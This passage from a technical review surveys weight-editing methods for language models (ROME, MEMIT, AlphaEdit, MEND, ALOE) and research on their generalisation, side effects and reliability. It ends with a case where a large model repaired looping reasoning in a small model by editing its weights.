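Only ROME did well on all three. Fifteen volunteers also compared its passages with those from the limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to prefer ROME's for consistency with the new fact, though they found them somewhat less fluent. We can infer little from these results about retraining on corrected reasoning, because the fine-tuning used only the statement of the new fact. The tests also involved installing falsehoods, whereas an engineer correcting a belief wants to remove one, which could be easier if the model also stores the truth.

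Locality scores in particular depend on how they are calculated. On zsRE, a set of questions about real facts, researchers often report the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers correctly. Models answer fewer than 30 percent of these correctly even before an edit. Wan and colleagues object that this score misses cases where an edit replaces one wrong answer with another, so they count how many answers stay the same. They test the model both by letting it write its answer unaided and by the more common method of feeding it the correct beginning of the answer (teacher forcing). Teacher forcing is easier for the model because an early mistake cannot affect the rest of the answer.

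### From one edit to thousands

ROME was designed to edit one fact, and its edits interfere with one another when they accumulate in the same matrix. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME's scores began to fall at 32 edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced MEMIT, which calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers.

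For a single layer, MEMIT collects the keys of all the new facts in a matrix K₁ and their new values in V₁, and computes the change Δ to W:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

R is the gap between the new values and what the layer returns now. C₀ has the same role as C in ROME, multiplied by a factor that sets how strongly the edit protects old associations against new ones. ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT finds the best compromise between old and new associations. In the two-dimensional example with C₀ equal to the identity, the MEMIT formula moves the output for the key (1, 0) only halfway to its new value, to (0.5, 0.5). Meng and colleagues suggest that this softer requirement is why ROME generalises better than MEMIT with only a few edits.

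The second part of the method spreads the edit across several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less damage. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. For each fact, the software finds a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at layer 8, at the last token of the subject. It then edits the six layers one at a time to close the gap between the current stream and that vector. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. After each edit, the software runs the model again, because changing one layer changes the keys that reach the next.

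After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 percent for efficacy, 88.6 for generalisation and 73.7 for locality, while ROME scored about 50 on all three. When MEMIT inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a task closer to what an engineer correcting a model needs, it scored 96.7 percent for efficacy and 89.7 for generalisation. Each edit works in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" require separate edits. MEMIT remains a standard point of comparison, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent methods that locate a fact and then edit it.

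MEMIT trades the accuracy of new facts against the preservation of old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove this trade-off by allowing changes only in directions that the old facts do not use. They take K₀, the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, and construct a projection matrix P that removes every direction in which those keys vary appreciably. Multiplying the change by P gives ΔPK₀ = 0, and therefore

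(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer returns the same values as before for every preserved key, however large the change. The projection does not depend on the new facts, so the software computes it once and reuses it. When edits are made in sequence, another term in the calculation penalizes changes that would undo earlier ones.

In the two-dimensional example, if the edit must preserve (0.6, 0.8), it can use only the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). If we ignore a term that limits the size of the change, the edit can still send (1, 0) to (0, 1) without changing (0.6, 0.8), but it also moves the unprotected key (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). If the edit had to preserve (0, 1) as well, no direction would remain and the edit would be impossible.

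Real keys vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues treat variation below a small cut-off as zero. Preservation is therefore approximate, and it covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample. AlphaEdit protects neighbouring facts better than MEMIT, but far from completely. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit's locality was 67.9 percent, compared with 51.6 for MEMIT and 89.5 before any edits. Its efficacy was 98.9 percent and its generalisation 94.2, while MEMIT scored about 65 on both.

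*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) independently confirmed these three scores. The advantage was uneven on newer model families, which Suresh and Hariharan attribute to assumptions about a model's architecture. Phi-3, for instance, merges matrices that the models in the original study keep separate. They also found that the protection weakens after about 5,000 edits.

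### Learning how to edit

Another approach trains a second network to produce the edits. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell et al., 2021) introduced an early example, MEND. Like fine-tuning, MEND starts with the gradient for the new fact. That gradient isn't calculated to handle rewordings of the fact or preserve other facts, so the second network learns to transform it into a better edit.

A matrix with d rows and d columns has a gradient of d² numbers, which would be impractical for the editor to process in full. For a single token, though, that gradient is the product of two vectors: u, the layer's input, and δ, which shows how the layer's output should change. The editor takes in these 2d numbers and returns two altered vectors, ũ and δ̃. The software then subtracts the matrix δ̃ũᵀ from W. This is a rank-one change, as in ROME, but its two factors come from a trained network instead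 of a formula.

*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) applies MEND to models that interpret medical images and describes how the editor is trained on many example edits. After each edit, the software checks whether it worked and penalises the editor if the model's predictions have changed on a few unrelated inputs. Once trained, the editor needs one forward and one backward pass through the model for each new edit.

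MEND does not rely on a theory of where facts are stored, but its results depend on the edits it was trained on. In tests by Meng and colleagues, training MEND on CounterFact raised generalisation from 65.4 to 97.0 percent but cut locality from 37.9 to 5.5 percent, so the editor had learned to spread the new answer almost everywhere. MEND also works poorly for many edits at once. It processed 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds, compared with more than seven hours for MEMIT, but at that number MEND's edits had almost no effect.

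### Whether localisation guides editing

ROME seems to depend on causal tracing to show which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues checked this by editing GPT-2 XL at many combinations of layer and token. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18, in the middle layers that tracing had identified. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

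An average over many facts can conceal what happens with each one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the region where ROME and MEMIT edit successfully. For each fact, they traced its effect at a given layer, edited that layer with ROME, and measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

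rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. If the model stores a fact in a particular layer, editing that layer ought to work best for that fact. They found no such relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative, at −0.13.

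The result calls for some caution because ROME's average rewrite score exceeded 96 percent at every layer the researchers tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held when they measured success on rewordings and neighbouring facts, and when they edited by fine-tuning. Instead of inserting a falsehood, they also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer from the corrupted run, and forcing the right answer despite noise in the subject. In these tasks, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation. It helped most with forcing the answer despite noise, which closely resembles tracing but has little practical use.

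Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information that the model stores elsewhere, because a strong enough addition to the stream at one layer may outweigh what several other layers supply. They credit tracing with helping to establish that MLPs at the last token of the subject are generally a good place to edit, but it did not show which layer to choose for a particular fact. Their experiments cover simple facts in two models of up to 6 billion weights, so the results could differ for other kinds of knowledge or in larger models.

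An example from Benz and colleagues fits the idea that an edit overrides a stored fact rather than replacing it. They edited GPT-2 XL to give Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. In the unedited model, signs of South Africa first appeared among the likely next words at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the most likely word by layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored fact, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. Tracing would have pointed to layer 7 instead of 17, but editing layer 7 gave similar results.

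They also found that the traced layer changes with the wording. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, it was layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the sentence. Tracing may predict so little because it reflects the sentence as much as the fact, though this evidence comes from only a few cases in one small model.

Some recent work chooses layers without tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits models' moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer set in a public software library. Wan and colleagues test different layers in each model before choosing where to attach a new neuron. Both approaches fit the finding that the choice of layer matters more than the trace, though neither shows that tracing is unnecessary.

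This helps an engineer correcting the swallow belief, because an edit may succeed even if the engineer does not know exactly where the belief is stored. But it also makes a successful edit weak evidence that the engineer understands how the model encodes the belief, or that the edit has removed it.

### What to write and where it applies

In ROME's formula, the factor L determines what the edit adds to the layer's output, and the factor C⁻¹k determines which keys receive the addition and how strongly. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) calls these factors the write and the address, and argues that earlier editing methods concentrate on the write. ROME does not train the address to distinguish a rewording of the question from a question about a neighbouring fact.

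Any method that only changes W also faces a mathematical limit. A matrix treats (0.6, 0.8) as 0.6 times (1, 0) plus 0.8 times (0, 1). If an edit moves the value of (1, 0) and leaves that of (0, 1) alone, it must also move the value of (0.6, 0.8). ALOE avoids this by adding a gate for each edit. For a single edit, the new output of the layer is

output = Wh + g·u, where g = φ(α(a·ĥ − τ))

Here h is the pattern of neuron activations, called the key in ROME, and ĥ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The vector u is the write and a is the address. The gate g depends on how closely ĥ matches a. The threshold τ sets how close the match must be, α sets how sharply the gate opens, and φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is exactly 0 well below the threshold. If a = (1, 0) and τ = 0.8, the key (0.6, 0.8) has a match of 0.6, so its value does not change if the gate is sharp enough. The key (1,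 0) still receives the edit.

Li and colleagues train the address to open the gate for rewordings of the question and keep it closed for other questions. These include unrelated questions and questions about a different attribute of the same subject, such as where the swallow winters or what it eats. They then adjust the address using activations recorded while the model generates text, because these differ from the activations recorded while it reads text. Once the addresses are set, the software calculates all the writes together, since the gates of different edits may overlap. The finished gates are part of the layer, so the model needs no outside component, although each edit adds storage and computation.

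Wan and colleagues separate the two decisions differently. A small network first predicts whether a question concerns an edited fact. If it does, a generator produces the weights of one additional neuron for that question; otherwise, the neuron's weights are zero.

Li and colleagues tested ALOE with between 839 and 1,301 edits on three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They required the model to write exactly the right answer, a stricter standard than comparing two probabilities. Efficacy was between 0.955 and 0.999, and locality between 0.981 and 1.000. Under the same conditions, AlphaEdit's locality on Llama 3.1 fell to between 0.33 and 0.58. But ALOE's generalisation was only 0.217 to 0.472, below the best results of the older methods on each model. This is because the gates opened much less for reworded questions. In one edited model, they opened to an average of 0.057 for rewordings,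 compared with 0.860 for the original questions.

Separating the write from the address therefore makes the failure easier to diagnose but does not yet fix it. Most ALOE edits do not correct a belief by Kassner and colleagues' test, which checks whether answers stay consistent when a question is reworded. The edits change the answer to one wording, but the model still gives the old answer to others.

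## What a weight edit leaves unchanged or damages

An edit can hold when the question is reworded and still fail to correct the belief. Kassner and colleagues' test also requires the model to get the implications right, and a model that now calls the swallow a bird under every wording may still say it has gills. The model may also call the swallow a fish again once it starts to reason, or lose unrelated knowledge because of the edit.

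### Implied facts

Besides efficacy, generalisation and locality, researchers score whether a model also accepts what an edited fact implies. In 2021, Hase and colleagues measured how often an updated model's answers followed from its new belief. For example, a model that now believes a viper is a vertebrate should also say that a viper has a brain. Two later test sets focus on these implications, known as ripple effects. RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues (2024), tests facts that should change along with the edited one. MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues (2023), uses multi-hop questions, which a model can answer only by combining the edited fact with another. "What does a swallow breathe with?" is a two-hop question if the model has to combine the facts that a swallow is a bird and that birds breathe with lungs.

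Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) call this score portability in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, using questions from zsRE. The model wrote its answers unaided, and a second model judged whether each meant the same as the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the edited questions and to questions about facts the edits imply, for single edits and for edits that accumulate in the same model.

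| Method | Edited question, single edit | Implied facts, single edit | Edited question, accumulated edits | Implied facts, accumulated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 36.0 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 | 46.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 41.9 | 90.0 | 45.3 |

SCR looks up the new fact in an outside store and adds it to the prompt, without changing any weights. The model's score on implied facts was still only half its score on the edited questions, so part of the shortfall must come from the model's reasoning or from the questions themselves. But the weight edits did much worse. AlphaEdit produced the new answer more often than ROME but got only half as many implied facts right as ROME did. Its protection of old facts may also keep a new fact from affecting them. On Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model of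 the same size, AlphaEdit scored 69.5 percent on the edited questions after the full sequence of edits, but only 8.6 percent on implied facts.

### Which beliefs ought to change

A test of implied facts needs a set of correct answers, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody can write one. Model editing is a form of belief revision, and philosophers have worked for decades on how a rational reasoner should absorb new information but have not agreed on a solution.

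Most claims that deny a former belief leave several possibilities open. If an edit removes "swallows are fish" and puts nothing in its place, the swallow might be a bird, a mammal or an insect, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so it is unclear what probability the model should now assign to Obama being American.

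Adding "swallows are birds" narrows the choice but doesn't determine how to revise the beliefs behind the error. In the example from Niwa and colleagues, the model reached its conclusion from premises about the gills of fish and the swimming motion of swallows. A reasoner who learns that the conclusion is false has to give up one of the premises or the inference from them. Under one classical theory, the reasoner should give up whatever explains least and carries least information, but there is no accepted standard for deciding which belief that is.

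The conclusions a model should draw from an edit also depend on its other beliefs. If it believes that birds have gills, it can rationally conclude from "swallows are birds" that swallows have gills. Counting this answer as a failure of the edit would be a mistake, because the error comes from a different false belief. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier research on editing that checked a model's background beliefs before judging its conclusions.

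The more important a belief is, the harder it is to list its consequences. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Yet engineers would most like to test their methods on these core beliefs.

This objection applies more strongly to tests that install falsehoods than to corrections. If an edit places the Space Needle in London, nobody can look up what else would then be true. After correcting a model's belief about what swallows breathe with, an engineer can compare its answers with the facts, without deciding what a rational reasoner would have inferred from the edit alone. But nearly all evaluations of editing turn true answers into false ones, which probably makes the methods look better than they are. In their 2021 experiments, Hase and colleagues found that correcting a model's errors was harder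 than replacing its answers with similar ones.

It is also unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. A model trained on many people's writing may simulate authors with different beliefs, and a bare statement about swallows doesn't specify which authors' beliefs should change. An edit could then work in encyclopaedia-style text but not in casual conversation. Training a model to give truthful and consistent answers probably pushes it towards a single set of beliefs, but nobody knows how far.

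Hase and colleagues tested edits on artificial data, for which they could calculate the correct results exactly. They generated sentences about people and places from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and added dependencies, so that someone who studied at a school of architecture, for example, would probably be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate how probable each related belief should be after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian model's, so edits fall short even when there is no dispute about what should follow from them.

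### Answers in ordinary use

Many published success rates were measured with teacher forcing rather than on answers the model writes unaided. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that teacher forcing inflates scores substantially. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with 1,000 zsRE facts in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. It tested AlphaEdit and two newer methods: RLEdit, which uses rewards to learn how to edit, and UltraEdit, which needs no training. The table gives efficacy in percent.

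| Method | Teacher forcing | Unaided, exact match | Unaided, judged by a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

The unedited model scored nearly 46 percent with teacher forcing, so a large part of a high score may not come from the edit. Exact matching makes scores too low because it counts synonyms as wrong. But the scores given by the stronger model, which accepts synonyms, are also well below the teacher-forcing scores. For RLEdit and UltraEdit, they are even lower than the exact-match scores.

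The longer an edited model's answer, the more chances it has to return to the old belief. In some outputs from edited reasoning models, Ren and colleagues found that the model produced the correct next word and then reasoned its way back to the outdated fact. In others, it invented a plausible explanation to make the new answer fit, or strayed from the question. A model edited to call the swallow a bird could begin with "bird" and still conclude that it has gills. AlphaEdit averaged 35.5 across the four scores on Llama 3.1 and 24.2 on the reasoning model. Two models are not enough to show that reasoning causes the difference, but current models usually reason before they answer, so a correction has to persist through that reasoning.

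Most tests also use facts that fit into a subject, a relation and an object. Ren and colleagues tested edits that add events, which involve several people, places and attributes. Most weight-editing methods did poorly even with a single event and failed almost completely when events were added one after another. AlphaEdit, which had worked with simple facts, also did much worse on events.

### Shortcuts

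Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, compare editing to an adversarial attack. An attacker looks for a tiny, imperceptible change to an image that makes a classifier give a chosen label. An editor likewise looks for the smallest change to a model that produces a chosen answer. Attacks succeed by exploiting meaningless shortcuts in the network, and the editing objective doesn't prevent edits from doing the same. An edit meant to teach a model that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English might just connect "Darrieux" with "English".

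To test for this, they edited models with either a statement or its negation, then asked the models to complete one or the other. A model edited with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" should not give "English" when asked to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They tried nine methods on two models of 7 to 8 billion weights, with 2,000 edits from each of four data sets. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama 3 gave the target word after being edited with MEMIT.

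| Edit | Question | CounterFact | zsRE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | is | 98.2 | 95.5 | 77.5 |
| is | is not | 69.4 | 87.0 | 6.2 |
| is not | is not | 97.8 | 94.8 | 73.7 |
| is not | is | 81.5 | 83.5 | 43.6 |

On CounterFact and zsRE, the word "not" made little difference, and the other eight methods gave similar results. On Wiki-Counterfact, however, the edited model rarely gave the target word when the question contained "not" and the edit did not, so Liu and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that every method collapses on every data set.

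The last row matters most for the swallow example, because an engineer might try to remove the false belief by editing in "A swallow is not a fish". If this edit behaved like those in the table, it would make the model more likely to say "fish". ROME's design may explain why. The layer retrieves the same value for "swallow" whether "is" or "is not" follows, and the software sets that value to make the target word, "fish", probable.

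A model might fail this test simply because it handles negation badly. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the model judged whether the edited statement was true or false, so the right answer no longer contained the target word. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5 wrote the new answer after 93.4 percent of MEMIT's edits but judged correctly in only 37.3 percent of cases, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on this test was lower than efficacy in 32 of the 36 combinations of method and data set. In three of the four exceptions, the edits had rarely worked.

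### Agreement without learning

Gu and colleagues call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer to an open question but doesn't select it from a list that also contains the old answer. They gave their edited models such a list for each of the 1,000 facts. Unedited Llama 3 chose the new answer 33.7 percent of the time. RLEdit raised this only to 41.9 percent and UltraEdit to 37.3 percent, although both made the model write the new answer far more often than that. RLEdit also made the new answer much more probable than the old one on average, so a test that compares probabilities, like the usual one on CounterFact, would not have revealed the problem.

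AlphaEdit showed almost no gap, as its models wrote exactly the new answer in 78.0 percent of cases and chose it from a list in 79.4 percent. The models could still be using a shortcut, because the list contains the target word and a bare association between "swallow" and "bird" would be enough to pick "bird". AlphaEdit did badly on the negation test, where such an association is a handicap.

The edits were also fragile when the prompt contained text supporting the old answer. Gu and colleagues had the unedited model write these passages. With them in the prompt, AlphaEdit's models chose the new answer in only 5.9 percent of cases, compared with 14.0 percent for the unedited model. Some shift towards the old answer is reasonable, because a trusted source deserves some weight, but an edit that left the model more open to its old error had not replaced the belief very securely. When the passage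 supported the new answer instead, the unedited model chose that answer 88.5 percent of the time. Putting the fact in the prompt was more effective than editing it into the weights with any of the three methods.

### Recovering the old fact

If the old answer returns so easily, the model may still contain it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by trying to undo edits without telling the model what the old answers were. They trained a mask K, a grid of zeros and ones with one entry for each weight in an edited matrix Ŵ, and multiplied the two entry by entry:

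masked weights = Ŵ ⊙ K

A zero in the mask deletes a weight, and a one leaves it at its edited value. The researchers trained the mask to make the original answer more probable than the new one, delete as few weights as possible, and keep the model's output close to the original model's. They trained a single mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits and then applied it to 1,700 other edits. If each edit had changed its fact in a different way, one mask should not have worked for all of them.

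Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2 percent of cases. The mask deleted between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the weights in the layer. With it, the models preferred the original answer in 68 to 82 percent of new cases for ROME and 70 to 78 percent for MEMIT. These results cover three models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The new facts were not used to train the mask, so their original answers presumably came from what the model still stored. However, they involved the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask might work less well on other kinds of fact.

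Holmov and colleagues then found that, in GPT-2 XL, ROME had increased the edited layer's direct contribution to the answer about 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention in later layers passed on this unusually strong signal, while the later MLPs behaved much as they did for an unedited fact. The mask eliminated the extra attention and had little effect on the MLPs. Keeping the mask in place during editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98 to 38 percent, so the method seems to depend on the weights the mask deletes.

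This agrees with Benz and colleagues' example of Elon Musk's birthplace, where the edit seemed to override the stored fact. It could also explain the missing ripple effects. If an edit suppresses "fish" only when the model is about to name the kind of animal, then reasoning about breathing or nests may still draw on the old belief. The masking results make this explanation plausible, but they cover only the edited facts, not their implications.

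### Damage from a single edit

An edit can also harm unrelated knowledge. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Single ROME edits raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and a few extreme cases exceeded a million. The same method barely affected Llama 3.2, raising its perplexity from 9.46 to 9.59. MEMIT made 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL at once and raised its perplexity by only 0.1.

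*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh et al., 2025) proposes that an edit causes such damage by distorting how the model represents related things. Models often arrange these in a shape that reflects how they are related. In Llama 3.1's activations, for example, the months of the year lie roughly on a ring. The shape helps the model infer facts it has never seen, because a position on the ring determines what comes one, two or three months later. An edit that moves one month can distort the whole ring.

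To study this in isolation, they trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 numbered entities. The entities form three separate rings, each in a different random order, and the facts state which entity lies one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another. The model learned between 94 and 99 percent of these facts, and its activations reproduced the rings. Nishi and colleagues then changed one fact with ROME and compared the distances between entities before and after:

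distortion = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

D contains the distance between every pair of entities in the original model, D′ contains those distances measured after the edit, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 0 means every distance stayed the same, and a value of 1 means the changes were as large overall as the original distances.

The damage depended on how far the edit moved the answer. When the new answer was next to the old one on the ring, the distortion was about 1.8, and accuracy on the relations ROME was supposed to preserve fell by 1.9 percentage points. When it was two places away, the distortion rose to about 21 and accuracy fell by 66.7 points. Correcting facts the model had learned wrongly also lowered its recall, by about 22 points on average. Among these corrections, distortion accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in accuracy.

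A two-layer model may be unusually fragile, so the researchers also edited Llama 3, using MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months, such as that August comes eight months after January. As the false answers moved further from the true ones, the ring became more distorted and the model did gradually worse on a general reasoning test. This was the same pattern as in the artificial world, though the effect was milder.

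For the swallow, this would mean that the disturbance from a correction depends on how the model arranges animals. If the model already associates swallows with wings and feathers, it may place them close to birds despite the false belief that they are fish. Correcting that belief would then disturb the model less than the apparent distance between fish and birds suggests.

### Many edits in sequence

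Damage usually grows as edits accumulate. Ren and colleagues measured a reasoning model's mathematical accuracy after editing it with different methods. Ten ROME edits lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points, but 100 lowered it to near zero. Ten MEND edits lowered it to zero. AlphaEdit kept it near the original level even after 100 edits. But Gu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit progressively lowered Llama 3's scores on several general benchmarks, so the method seems to delay the damage or limit it to some abilities.

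Ren and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for why editing should be risky at all. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. For each direction, the argument compares the change caused by an edit with the usual size of the activations:

relative change = |c| / s

Here c is the shift along that direction and s is the typical size of the activations along it before the edit. A shift of 0.01 is negligible if the typical size is 10, because the ratio is only 0.001, but it is 100 times the typical size if that size is 0.0001. In one middle layer of Llama 3.1, the typical sizes along the strongest and weakest directions differed by a factor of about 75 million. If successive edits push the same way, their shifts add up, and the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits.

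The arithmetic is correct, but it does not establish that large relative changes damage the model. A large relative change in a direction does no harm if later layers do not use that direction, and Ren and colleagues do not assume that the weak directions carry meaning. They support the link with correlations. For MEMIT and ROME, greater relative change went with lower efficacy (correlations of −0.96 and −0.86), while for AlphaEdit there was no significant relationship. Both relative change and damage tend to increase with the number of edits, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis that further experiments could refute.

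Edited facts are also hard to edit again. Gu and colleagues installed 1,000 correct answers, replaced them with false ones, and then restored the correct ones. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3 chose the correct answer 79.4 percent of the time after the first round but only 56.8 percent after the third. Another edit may not fully reverse a mistaken correction, so an engineer would do better to keep a copy of the original weights.

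### Whether to edit models at all

In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (2023), Pinter and Elhadad questioned whether models should be edited at all. Ren and colleagues summarise one of their objections as a conflict between the goal of factual consistency and the objective of pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting text whether or not the text is true. Learning to predict a fixed body of text never requires a model to revise a belief, so Hase and colleagues see little reason to expect that a few more steps of similar training will make it revise one rationally. But they also mention that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved reliable, which suggests that they have some ability to weigh new information.

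The practical alternative is to leave the weights alone and give the model retrieved facts, as SCR does. SCR did better than every weight edit that Ren and colleagues tested, but they do not want their results to count as a wholesale rejection of editing. They think edits may still work under careful constraints. An edited model also runs as fast as before, whereas retrieval slows each answer. Despite their twelve objections, Hase and colleagues maintain that developers need some way to control what a model knows, and that changes to pretraining and fine-tuning have not provided an efficient one.

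Which side is right probably depends on the belief. Retrieval suits a fact like the name of the prime minister, because a question that depends on it will usually mention the office. Core knowledge is harder to correct this way. The belief that swallows are fish might affect an answer about where to put a nest box, and the software would have to identify a note on how swallows are classified as relevant to that question.

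Some of the failures are specific to certain editing methods. AlphaEdit avoids the rapid collapse of ROME and MEND, and the gap between writing an answer and choosing it was large only for RLEdit and UltraEdit. In 2021, Hase and colleagues found that a learned editor failed almost completely at making several updates in a row, but did better than ordinary optimisers after they trained it on sequences of updates. Holmov and colleagues tested only ROME and MEMIT, so it is still unclear whether old facts are equally easy to recover after AlphaEdit or MEND.

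Missing ripple effects are harder to attribute to a single method. An edit calculated from one question and one answer contains nothing about lungs, so the model has to infer that swallows have them. An engineer can add implied facts to the edit, and Hase and colleagues included some when they trained their editor, but somebody has to list them first. The argument about weak directions also applies to any other change in the weights, including fine-tuning, and engineers have to decide which beliefs to revise whichever method they use. Retraining on corrected reasoning has one advantage here, because a trace that goes from "swallows are birds" to "swallows have lungs" puts the missing step into the training text.

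## Repairing a faulty mechanism by changing weights directly

A model can contain the information needed to answer a question and still fail because it computes the answer incorrectly. If one mechanism causes many such failures, a single weight edit might correct them all. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post published on 2 November 2026 by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT, describes a repair of this kind. GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, edited the weights of a language model thousands of times smaller. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model inspects another network's weights and selects what to change, without training or a fixed formula like ROME's.

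Such work can support three claims, which need separate evidence: that the editor found a fault by reading the weights alone, that it noticed the fault in the model's behaviour and then traced it to particular weights, or that its edit added knowledge the model did not have. The MIT repair is a case of tracing, because the fault was obvious from the model's answers.

### Endless reasoning in a small model

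Qwen3.5-0.8B is an open model with 873 million weights. In its thinking mode, it writes a reasoning trace before its answer, and the trace tends to repeat the same doubts until it reaches the token limit. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, 93 percent of the model's responses in this mode reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the model's weights, a Python environment and 50 forward passes, which are requests to run the model. According to the Russian news report *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), Astra studied the model's answers to training problems and linked the repetition to a direction in layers 15 and 19. The Russian business magazine Инк reported that the successful session took about 20 hours.

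Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the edited weights with the originals. Astra had changed the MLP's output matrix W in both layers, but only the columns that belong to 64 neurons. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or about 0.015 percent of the model. For those columns,

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

where u is a vector of length 1 along the direction Astra had identified. The edit measures how much each neuron writes along u and subtracts six times that amount, which leaves −5 times the original. If u = (1, 0) and a neuron used to add (0.2, 0.5) to the residual stream, it now adds (−1.0, 0.5). These neurons write 40 to 56 percent more along u in looping traces than in finished ones, so the edited model pushes back harder when it is looping.

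After the edit, only 33.1 percent of answers reached the token limit. Scores rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent on MATH-500, from 13.8 to 67.1 percent on GSM8K (a set of school word problems), and from 21 to 62.3 percent on IFEval (a test of whether a model follows instructions). Takehi and colleagues used the same settings before and after the edit, but the size of the gain depends on those settings. They allowed 32,768 tokens and applied a presence penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. When Syed ran the edited model with these settings, it scored 55.7 percent when graded the same way, and 52.1 percent when only finished answers counted. With 4,096 tokens and no penalty, the edit raised the score only from 15.4 to 18.9 percent.

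### The same fault, repaired by training

Syed then tried to find a repair through ordinary training. With thinking turned off, the unedited model answered each problem in the MATH training set four times. Syed kept 7,111 correct answers and rewrote them as finished reasoning traces. Syed then ranked the weights by the total size of their gradients on these examples and trained only the top-ranked weights. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved.

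| Model | Thinking, 4,096 tokens | Thinking, 32,768 tokens and penalty | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.4 | 7.9 | 41.0 |
| Astra's edit | 18.9 | 52.1 | 37.2 |
| Gradient edit, 140 weights | 39.0 | not tested | not reported |
| Gradient edit, 139,750 weights | 45.5 | 45.6 | 40.4 |

Training 140 weights produced most of the improvement that Syed obtained with a thousand times as many. A version with 1,398 weights needed only 50 examples and about two minutes of training. But the unedited model already solved 41.0 percent of the problems when it did not think first. The loops had kept it from using this ability in thinking mode, and Syed concludes that the gradient edits make thinking mode usable but add little reasoning ability.

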